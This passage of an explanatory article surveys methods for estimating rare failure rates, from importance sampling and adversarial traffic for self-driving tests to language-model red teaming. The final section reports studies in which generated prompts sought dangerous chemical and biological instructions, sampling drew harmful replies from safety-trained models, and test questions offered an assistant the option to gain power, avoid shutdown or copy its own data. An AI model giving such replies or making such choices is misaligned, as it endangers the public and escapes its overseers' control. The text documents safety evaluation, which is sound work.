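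The method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) draws tests from several proposals at once. It weights each test using the average of all the proposals, not just the one that produced it, which avoids a huge weight when one proposal happens to draw an input that another covers well. On a system with four failure regions and a failure rate of 6.4 in 100,000, its estimates varied by 4.7%. Estimates from a competing cross-entropy method varied by 45%, and in the run the paper illustrates, that method found only two of the four regions. Helal and Elvira's method still needs enough proposals. With 200 samples per proposal, using two proposals instead of six raised the typical error from about 4% to 34%.

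Kinnear and DiazDelaO search for the failure regions first and estimate the failure rate afterwards. Each search follows a single chain towards failure and avoids regions that earlier searches have reached. To decide whether two inputs belong to the same region, the program tests the point halfway between them. If that point is further from failure than both inputs, the program treats the inputs as belonging to separate regions. It then fits a proposal distribution that covers all the regions and applies importance weights, so that a region with many tests but little real traffic doesn't distort the estimate.

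On a simulated vehicle suspension with three inputs and a failure rate of 1.32 in a million, this gave an average estimate of 1.42 in a million with about 2,200 tests. A method closely related to subset simulation found no failures in 100 runs of about 16,500 tests each. Kinnear and DiazDelaO limited their method to about ten starting points and warn that it will almost certainly underestimate the failure rate if the important regions outnumber the starting points. If the method finds nearly as many regions as the limit allows, the tester should raise the limit and start again.

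### Statistical certificates

Someone approving a system may want an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated confidence. The usual bounds for counts of failures don't apply when the failures have different weights. Dietrich and colleagues prove one that does. With confidence 1 − *β*, the failure rate is at most

estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*n*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) / (3(*n* − 1)),

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* the largest possible weight. The defensive mixture keeps *W* small.

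The simulated drone failed to stay between two heights about 1.37% of the time. With a million flights and 99.9999% confidence, the weighted upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random flights. The targeted region missed some failures, but the certificate is still valid because the ordinary part of the mixture can sample them.

With few tests, this certificate can give a looser bound than random testing. At the depot, 5,000 tests from the 15% mixture would typically give a 95% upper bound of about 0.49%, because the last term alone adds 0.2 percentage points. Ten failures in 5,000 random tests give a bound of about 0.34%. By the same formulas, the weighted bound becomes tighter than the random-testing bound only at around a million tests. The mixture gives a more precise estimate at 5,000 tests, but this method of proving a bound is too conservative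 to reflect that precision.

Wang and colleagues prove a different guarantee for splitting, which holds even if the tester stops early. Under their assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate stays below 20 times the true failure probability at every step. This guarantee doesn't show that a system is safe, because it limits only overestimation, and an estimate that misses most of the failures would still satisfy it.

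### Checking the estimate

The *effective sample size* shows how far a few large weights dominate an estimate:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

The depot's even split produced 400 failures with a weight of 0.02 and one with a weight of 1.98, which gives an effective sample size of about 24. The 401 failures therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 24 failures from random testing would, which matches the relative error of 20%. The same calculation over all 5,000 tests gives about 2,550, but this is a poor measure of the failure rate's precision because most of those tests passed.

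Helal and Elvira calculate the effective sample size during the search. If it falls below half the number of samples assigned to a proposal, they shrink the differences between the weights before updating that proposal. They acknowledge that the measure has drawbacks. A serious one is that it does not account for failures that no test reached. If none of the depot's 2,500 ordinary photographs happens to fail, the 400 dim failures all have the same weight, so the effective sample size rises from 24 to 400 while the estimated failure rate falls to 0.16%.

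Repeating the procedure from new random starting points reveals some of these problems. If five runs give failure rates that differ by a factor of 50, the tester knows that none of them is reliable. But runs can also agree because they share the same error. Kinnear and DiazDelaO simulated two masses on springs, whose failures fall into two separate regions. In the version with 100 inputs, the estimates from 100 runs of the cross-entropy method varied by only 6%, but their average was about a third of the true rate. Gao and Karniadakis's light-tailed runs on the three-region problem varied by 7% but were 24% off.

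The random reference sample can expose a mistake that every run shares. Suppose the tester has tested only dim photographs and estimates a failure rate of 0.16%. At that rate, the expected number of failures among the depot's 5,000 random parcels is eight. The sample contains ten, a difference that chance easily explains. Checking which parcels failed is much more informative, because there is an 86% chance that at least one of the sample's failures involves a photograph that isn't dim. A single such failure proves that the estimate omits failures outside dim photographs.

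If all the failures in the reference sample are dim, other kinds of failure could still affect up to 0.06% of parcels, by the 3/*n* rule. The tester can report that upper limit alongside the 0.16%. If the estimated failure rate were one in a million, the same limit would be 600 times the estimate, and a missed failure region ten times as large as the estimate would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the sample.

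## Finding failures in systems that almost never fail

To steer tests towards failure, a tester needs a few known failures or a graded score that drops as failure gets closer. Uesato and colleagues had neither for their simulated humanoid. Each run recorded only whether the humanoid fell, so the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting would have had no graded score for ranking runs, and collecting enough failures at random would have taken far more runs than training the agent did.

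Earlier versions of the same agent had failed much more often, though, and the training program could record those failures at no extra cost.

### Learning from weaker versions

For each training run, Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting conditions, the outcome, the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions to make it try new things. They threw away the early runs, in which the agent failed very often, and trained a failure predictor on the last 150,000 runs for one agent and the last 200,000 for another. Because the predictor takes the stage of training as an input, it can learn how failures become rarer as the agent improves.

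The reasoning is easiest to follow in an idealised case, where the failure probability is a product:

failure probability = (difficulty of the starting conditions) × (weakness of the version).

A version that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many failures for learning which starting conditions are difficult. The finished agent's weakness is still hard to estimate, but a search doesn't need that estimate, because multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change their order.

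The tester at the parcel depot could try this without collecting new photographs. If an early version of the vision model fails on 5% of parcels, running it on the 5,000 existing photographs would produce about 250 failures instead of 10.

To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues draw 1,000 starting conditions from the operating distribution, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and run only the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the agent doesn't fail, they draw a new set and repeat, which keeps the search from using all its runs on one mistaken prediction. Sets ten times as large made the search about twice as fast, so the conditions the predictor ranked highest were more likely to cause failures than others it ranked high.

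They tried this on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. Its test input was the shape of the track. The other was the humanoid, which started from a standing pose and had to stay upright. The search figures below are medians over five agents of each kind.

| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
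| to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in runs because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing needed 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure. The guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, which makes it about 60 times faster overall.

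### Sampling by the square root

The lower half of the table concerns estimates that land within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For these, Uesato and colleagues use importance weights, with a proposal distribution designed for systems that behave randomly. If *o*(*x*) is the probability of starting condition *x* in real use and *f*(*x*) the probability that the agent fails from there, the variance is smallest when

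*q*(*x*) is proportional to *o*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*).

If a system always gives the same result on the same input, *f* is 0 or 1 and the square root changes nothing, but it makes a large difference when *f* lies in between. Suppose a humanoid starts equally often from two poses, and falls 64% of the time from one and 1% of the time from the other. The formula gives the more dangerous pose 8 times as many tests, since √0.64 is 0.8 and √0.01 is 0.1. This cuts the variance to less than half that of random testing. Testing in proportion to *f* itself would give that pose 64 times as many tests and produce more failures, but the estimate would be no more precise than with random testing, because the occasional fall from the safer pose would carry a very large weight.

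To draw from this distribution, the program picks a starting condition as it would occur in real use, keeps it with probability √*f*, and otherwise discards it and picks another. It runs the agent only from the conditions it keeps. To estimate the failure rate, it scores each failure as 1/√*f* and every other run as zero, averages the scores, and multiplies the result by the mean of √*f* over the operating distribution. A wrong *f* makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that *f* is never zero where the agent can fail.

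Estimation was 14 times faster than random testing for driving and 34 times faster for the humanoid, compared with 198 and about 3,100 times for search. Estimation gains less because it has to cover every common kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, so they could check the estimates. If the predictor had largely missed some common kind of failure, the estimates would often have failed to match those rates.

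Developers with a product to ship can't run 20 million tests for a check like this. Uesato and colleagues suggest that they run random and guided tests side by side, and use the estimate from the random tests if those tests find several failures. In the worst case, this requires twice as many tests as random testing alone.

The same predictor can help developers choose a version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. With guided testing, the researchers soon eliminated the weak ones and picked a version more than three times as reliable. Releasing the latest version would have been a poor rule, because reliability went up and down during training.

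### Whether weak and strong versions fail alike

Those ups and downs are a reason for some caution about the approach. If a later version can be worse than an earlier one, training may create new weaknesses as well as remove old ones, and the failures of past versions would not help find the new ones.

The simplest test is to run the finished agent on the inputs that made it fail during training. On the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues found a failure this way after a median of about 10,000 runs, eleven times faster than random testing but 300 times slower than the predictor. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old failures recurred. For driving, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused failures in training could occur in the test, and the finished agent drove them all safely.

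The predictor still worked for those driving agents. An agent can master the bends it crashed on but remain weak on similar ones, which a predictor can recognize and a replay of earlier crashes cannot.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023) examined this more thoroughly in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Their tool, Indago, also learns from failures during training, but it can search by hill climbing instead of choosing the best of many random inputs. The search can start from an old failure. It changes the setting that most affects the predicted failure probability, and if the prediction rises, it keeps the change and continues from there. Indago can also use a genetic algorithm, which does something similar with a population of inputs and combines them with one another. Both methods run the agent only after the search has settled on an input.

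The experiments tested three agents, one that parked a car, one that made a humanoid walk and one that drove a car along a road. The figures are average failures per 100 tests.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| best of many random inputs, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
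| Indago, genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found more failures, but they were much more alike. In most of its 42 driving failures, the car followed a similar path. Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing for this reason. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) makes input variety a second goal of Indago's search, alongside the predicted chance of failure.

Old failures were a good guide in this experiment. In the parking task, replaying them caused 31 failures, more than either kind of search. Biagiola and Tonella then made the test harder for their own method by training new agents in easier surroundings, such as a car park with no other parked cars, so that the finished agents would handle nearly every situation in which they had failed before. Replaying old failures now caused one failure per 100 tests in parking, one for the humanoid and two in driving,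 about as many as random testing.

Indago still found 3 failures per 100 in each task when it learned from pass-or-fail results. When it learned from a graded score, it found 3 in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. The score measured how long the car took to park, how close the humanoid came to falling, or how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. This is fairly strong evidence that weak spots can remain after the failures that first revealed them are gone, and that near misses in training are worth recording.

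It's weaker evidence about systems that almost never fail, because these agents failed in about 1 random test in 100, roughly a thousand times as often as the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues. The original experiment with five agents is still the main support for failures as rare as the humanoid's.

Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the failed tasks weren't impossible by training the agents further on the failing inputs. Every agent learned to handle them. A tester with enough compute for further training could use the same check to filter out some of the spurious failures that an expert would otherwise have to identify.

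The depot's tester can check the assumption. If the early version's failures were unrelated to the final model's, the early version would missort about 5% of any group of parcels, including the ten that the final model missorts. It would then get three or more of those ten wrong only about once in 90 tries. If it gets eight of them wrong, the two versions clearly share weaknesses, although the final model also has two failures that the early version didn't. When the final model has no known failures, the tester can compare pairs of earlier versions instead, to see whether the failures of one predicted those of the next.

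### A predictor with few failures to learn from

Indago's predictor was trained on imbalanced data. After discarding the first 30% of the training data, Biagiola and Tonella had 206 failures for parking, 270 for the humanoid and 194 for driving, out of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 runs per task. They used class weights and chose the settings that gave the highest precision with at least 10% recall. They reasoned that missing many failures is acceptable in a search, but false alarms waste tests.

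The chosen parking predictor had 24% precision and 17% recall, and the chosen driving predictor had 25% precision and 12% recall. Both were good enough to guide a search, because the search depends only on their rankings.

*Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis by Montero González (2025), replaced the parking predictor with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network learns a range of plausible values for each weight, where an ordinary network learns only one, and draws from that range for every prediction. This makes it less likely to rely too much on the few failures in the training data, which were about 2% of the examples.

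| | Original network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 11% | 19% |
| Recall | 48% | 31% |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Failures found per run of 50 tests | 15.0 | 19.1 |

The Bayesian network ranks inputs no better overall than the original network, yet it found 28% more failures, and they covered a wider range of behaviour. The gain in precision may explain this, because a genetic algorithm tests only the inputs with the very highest predictions, which have little effect on the area under the ROC curve. But Montero González tuned the new network over 144 combinations of settings and did not tune the original, so some of the difference may come from tuning. Small trials are also very noisy. Two candidate networks with identical test scores averaged 10.0 and 16.8 failures over three runs each. The final comparison used 50 runs and is more reliable.

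Montero González copied and slightly altered the failures but rejected SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, because a car park layout halfway between two that cause crashes may be easy to park in.

### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

A starting pose is enough to define a test of the humanoid, but a test of a self-driving car also depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment. If a simulator updates ten times a second and each nearby vehicle can change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 accelerations, even a short drive can unfold in more ways than anyone could list. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to test the car. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a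 reward.

If the reward comes only with a crash, the network faces the curse of rarity, because nearly all of its experience is uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore remove uneventful steps from the training data. At each step, a formula gives a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They use this estimate to choose which steps to remove, then join the remaining ones as if they had followed each other directly.

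The first test was the simple task of causing as many crashes as possible with the eight nearest vehicles. The deletions removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the full data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes from behind and hit the car. The deletions removed the 28 uneventful steps between these two moves, so the reward for the crash passes directly back to the cut-in that made it possible.

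Traffic like this finds failures but gives no crash rate, because real drivers don't conspire. For the crash rate, Feng and colleagues make all vehicles follow a model of ordinary driving based on recordings of real traffic, and they interfere only at critical moments and with only one vehicle. The network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a particular dangerous manoeuvre. Its other options share the remaining probability in their usual proportions. Each drive then has a weight, which is the product over all its moments of

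(probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic) / (its probability in the test).

Suppose an ordinary driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the trained traffic does so once in 10. A drive with the cut-in counts for 0.001 of a normal drive, and one without it counts for 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The ratio is exactly 1 at every moment when the network doesn't alter the traffic, so the product of the ratios doesn't vary too widely between drives. If the network altered every move of every vehicle, hundreds of ratios would be multiplied together and a few drives would dominate the estimate.

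The network therefore loses points for each crash in proportion to the crash's weight, so it learns to make the crashes that matter most in ordinary traffic happen often, each with a small weight. The training data had to come from a fixed way of driving, because when the network learned from its own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate came out too low.

The table gives the number of drives needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate.

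| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the short highway, crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold. About 30 crashes are enough for this precision when they all have equal weight. The trained traffic needed about 290 because some of its crashes had much more weight than others.

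Feng and colleagues also checked the result by running 234 million drives in ordinary traffic on that highway, and the crash rates agreed. The mix of crash types and the speeds at impact agreed too, but those comparisons are rough because, at the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives, ordinary traffic would have produced only about 37 crashes.

The test-track results are harder to judge. The speed-ups are nearly a hundred times larger than in simulation, and nobody can drive 25 million ordinary test laps to confirm them. The confidence interval would not reveal a common kind of crash that the trained traffic never produced. A few thousand simulated drives of the same car in ordinary traffic would not help either, because the crash rate is around one in a million.

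### Sorting moments in three passes

Feng and colleagues use a formula to decide which moments are critical. Many systems have no known good formula, so Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) learn one from data in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. They used two simulated tasks, landing a lunar lander without crashing and keeping a two-legged walker from falling. Safe moments outnumbered critical ones by 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker.

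The first pass discards easy cases. A network learns to give every critical moment a higher score than every safe one, using the loss

−ln *σ*(score of a critical moment − score of a safe moment),

where *σ* is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. The researchers then drop everything below a threshold low enough to keep nearly all the critical moments. For the lander, this removed 95% of the safe moments and kept 99.3% of the critical ones, which brings the ratio down from 12,600 to 1 to about 630 to 1.

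A second network, trained only on the remaining data, separates the harder cases. One of its two branches trains on critical and safe moments in equal proportions, and the other trains on them in their natural proportions. In the third pass, reinforcement learning adjusts the last layers of this network using only runs that ended in failure.

| Share correctly identified after each pass | Lander, safe | Lander, critical | Walker, safe | Walker, critical |
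|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 95.0% | 99.3% | 79.4% | 87.6% |
| second | 98.4% | 99.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| third | 99.1% | 99.2% | 91.7% | 93.1% |

Bai and colleagues describe the result as high precision and high recall. The recall is high, but their figures don't support the claim of high precision at the ratios they report. The lander has 12,600 safe moments for each critical one, so a false-alarm rate of 0.94% produces about 120 false alarms for every correct one. For the walker, it's about 1,400. The lander's predictor would still be very useful for choosing tests, since the moments it flags are about 100 times as likely to be critical as random ones.

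The method also needs a supply of critical moments to learn from, so it can't help a tester who has no failures at all.

### Generating whole scenes

Changing one setting at a time works when a test is a short list of numbers. A steering input that varies over 50 seconds, or a street full of moving people, has too much internal structure for this, and most random changes would produce implausible inputs. Generative models may help because they learn from examples what plausible inputs look like.

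Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. They train it on inputs together with the system's recorded responses. A second network learns from the tests run so far to give each pair a score *S*, which is higher the closer the system comes to failing. The program then nudges every step of the generation towards higher scores, so that it draws examples in proportion to

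(probability under the diffusion model) × e^(*βS*).

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. With *β* = 20, each 0.1 increase in score multiplies an example's frequency, relative to its original frequency, by e², or about 7.4. Among all distributions with the same average score, the tilted one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting makes failures more frequent if they tend to score higher than passes. Tilting does not help if the scores are uninformative.

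The program sends only the generated input to the real simulator and throws away the predicted response. Any failure it reports is therefore a real failure of the simulated system, even if the diffusion model predicts that system's behavior poorly.

Khandait and colleagues compared this with FReaK, an established search tool that approximates the system with simple equations. The results were mixed:

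- On an automatic gearbox with ten requirements, FReaK broke every requirement in all ten attempts, usually within nine simulations. DiffTilt never broke three of them. Two of the three concern gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so there is nothing for the search to follow.
- On a line of five cars, DiffTilt was clearly better on one complicated requirement, which it broke in 10 to 18 simulations on average, against 110 for FReaK. On another it succeeded in at most 3 of 10 attempts, and FReaK in all ten.
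- On six tractor-trailer tasks, DiffTilt succeeded every time. FReaK did so on two of the tasks and in only 1 to 8 of 10 attempts on the rest.

The tractor-trailer result is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems. The requirement there is that the vehicle never reaches its goal, so a "failure" is a successful manoeuvre. DiffTilt also had a more detailed score to guide it than FReaK, which can't use scores of that kind.

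These counts exclude the 4,000 recorded examples used to train the diffusion model. When trained on only 500, DiffTilt failed completely on two of the tractor-trailer tasks. Since 4,000 random tests would probably reveal any failure more common than 1 in 1,300, a tester with a single requirement to check might not need the search. The method makes more sense when the tester has many requirements for one system, because the same diffusion model, which took under four hours to train, works for all of them.

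For driving, researchers are also turning to world models, networks that learn from recordings to generate how a street scene will continue. *CounterScene* (2026) uses one for safety tests in which the scene responds to the car. It changes scenes by reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. A world model can show the car realistic images of situations that nobody has filmed. But the recordings it learns from are mostly of uneventful driving and include few of the moments just before a crash, which are the ones testers want it to generate accurately.

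### Simulated failures and real roads

Feng and colleagues call their estimated crash rate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the rate they would get by testing in their simulated ordinary traffic. That traffic is a model fitted to recordings, so the model's errors carry over to the estimate.

The errors are likely to be largest where they most affect the estimated crash rate. Suppose the recordings contain only four sharp cut-ins of a certain kind. The frequency of such cut-ins is then uncertain by about 50%, since the relative error is one divided by the square root of the number recorded. If these cut-ins cause half of the simulated crashes, the crash rate is uncertain by about 25%, and simulating more drives does not reduce that uncertainty.

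Feng and colleagues vary the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but leave two other causes of crashes, weather and roadworks, for later. Their test-track experiments used a real car, which removed the error that comes from simulating brakes and steering. The other vehicles were simulated, however, so the tests could not show whether the car would fail to see a real lorry against a low sun.

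Neither they nor Uesato and colleagues compared simulated failures with crashes on public roads. The further training that Biagiola and Tonella used shows that a task can be done in the simulator, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever face that task outside it.

At the depot, the tester could easily make this comparison by taking 20 failures from the simulator, printing the labels, setting the lamps and the belt to match, and sending the parcels through. If 12 of the 20 fail again, about 60% of the simulated failures are real, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. The tester should draw the 20 in proportion to their importance weights, so that the 60% applies to the estimated failure rate and not just to the kinds of failure that the search produced most often.

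The tester also has to use the simulator to recreate the ten real failures from the reference sample. If the model handles four of them correctly there, the simulator is missing something that matters, perhaps the creases in plastic wrap, and no search in it would have found those four failures. Waymo and other companies with large fleets can do the same with their cars' past crashes, but those crashes involved older software, and the latest version may no longer fail in the same way.

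## Rare failures of language models

A language model is easier to test than a car in one respect, because testers can send it exactly the text a user would send, without relying on a simulator. But they can try far fewer prompts than users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users then send it billions a day. A model that fails once in a million replies will produce about 1,000 failures in a billion replies, but a tester who collects 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of seeing none.

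### Rare prompts and rare replies

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get thousands of harmless replies and then a harmful one. If the program always picks the most likely token, each prompt gets the same reply every time, and the only randomness is in which prompts the model receives.

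Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. With *e*(*x*) for this probability and *o*(*x*) for the frequency of prompt *x* in real use,

failure rate = Σ *o*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

Two models can have the same failure rate of one in a million for different reasons. One might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while the other fails on one reply in a million whatever the prompt. Testers have to search for the first model's bad prompts, because repeating a prompt gives them no new information. They can test the second model with any prompt, but need about a million replies to see a failure. Blocking the bad prompts would fix the first model, but the second needs a check on its replies.

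*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the random choice of tokens affects whether a model replies harmfully. The researchers sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five freely available, safety-trained models, without trying to trick them. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

| Model | Most likely token every time, one reply | At least one of 10,000 random replies |
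|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged just 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if none did. The last row suggests that its false-alarm rate is lower. The judge flagged a reply to only 17.9% of the requests sent to Olmo, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's replies can't be much above 1 in 50,000. If it is about as reliable on the other models, most of the requests it flagged for the first three did get a harmful reply.

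### Tests written by other models

People struggle to think of rare prompts, so testers have other models write them. Perez and colleagues explored this in 2022 as a way to automate red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Jones and colleagues did the same with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions.

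Other tests covered failures that can happen without a malicious user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Each prompt made the tested model an assistant with a particular personality in a field such as sales or medicine. Claude also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one of the two answers had the assistant gain power, avoid being switched off or move its own data elsewhere. The tests then showed which system prompts made the tested model choose that answer.

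A model that writes better prompts is not always worth its higher cost. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, assuming that a prompt from Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much. In one case, Sonnet's prompts were more effective one for one, but the best prompt came from Haiku when it wrote ten times as many. Forecasts based on a small trial of both models were correct about which was the better use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

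As with the depot's shiny parcels, the share of test prompts that cause failures is a poor estimate of the failure rate in real use. Suppose a model writes 1,000 test prompts of one kind and 300 cause failures. If real prompts of that kind cause failures equally often and make up one in 100,000 of all real prompts, they cause 3,000 failures per billion replies. If they make up only one in 10 million, they cause 30, although the test failure rate is 30% in both cases.

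In principle, importance weights can correct for this. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any red-teaming method can be used for estimation as long as the tester can calculate the weights. The tester can easily calculate the probability that the model that writes the test prompts produces a given prompt, by multiplying the token probabilities. But the probability that a user sends exactly that prompt is usually unknown, since most prompts longer than a few words have never been sent before. The tester can still classify a sample of real traffic and count how often each kind of prompt occurs.

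That count works only if prompts of the same kind fail about equally often, but small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to get around the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading prejudice, it rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite, so a tester who tried only the original would have judged the model safe on that request.

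Jones and colleagues warn that searches that optimise a prompt can also find failures too rare to come up in use, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts than a tester can run. They score each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that it causes a failure. Among prompts that have not yet caused one, this probability can range from one in a billion to one in a hundred. They use the highest probabilities in the tested set to predict how high the probabilities will go in a larger set.

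The method converts each elicitation probability *e* into a score *s* = −ln(−ln *e*), which rises as *e* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that for many distributions the upper tail takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the top of the distribution follows a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above *s*) = *as* + *b*, with *a* negative.

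They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that about one prompt in *n* exceeds, and converting it back gives the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts:

*s*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*, and *e*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*s*ₙ)).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the worst prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Going from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000 changes the exponent from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in prompts.

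| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A tester would need millions of replies to a single prompt to measure a one-in-a-million probability by sampling. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence per substance and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run. This method doesn't count other ways of giving the same information, so it understates the real risk, but it let them check the forecasts with little compute.

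To check the forecasts, the researchers split each set of 100,000 prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before the final stages of training. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

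The tail method's advantage was larger when estimating the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a limit that no test prompt had reached. The tail method was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one reply. This chance is 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where *e*ᵢ is the probability that a reply to prompt *i* is a failure. It can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a failure. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

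A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku omitted the fixed sentence, sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted any reply that contained a key term. The forecast of the worst elicitation probability was off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. For the multiple-choice questions, the average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed.

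Jones and colleagues suggest that going from these experiments to billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. The ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts cover one power of ten. A forecast for a billion prompts would extend the line fitted to them by another six powers of ten, twice as far as any of their checks. The forecast also depends on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which will not be the case when people keep changing their prompts until one works.

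### Estimating the rate over random prompts

Wu and Hilton try to estimate a language model's failure rate when the true rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and the budget is 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs. A "failure" means that the model's next token is one particular target token. They always take the most likely token, so the replies aren't random and all the rarity comes from the prompts. The prompts follow a distribution that they can write down exactly, such as English words drawn independently according to their frequency.

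They tried four methods. Two use importance sampling:

- **Independent tokens.** The program calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the model's score for the target, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately.
- **Random walk.** The program changes one token of a prompt at a time and favours changes that raise the target's score. This can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

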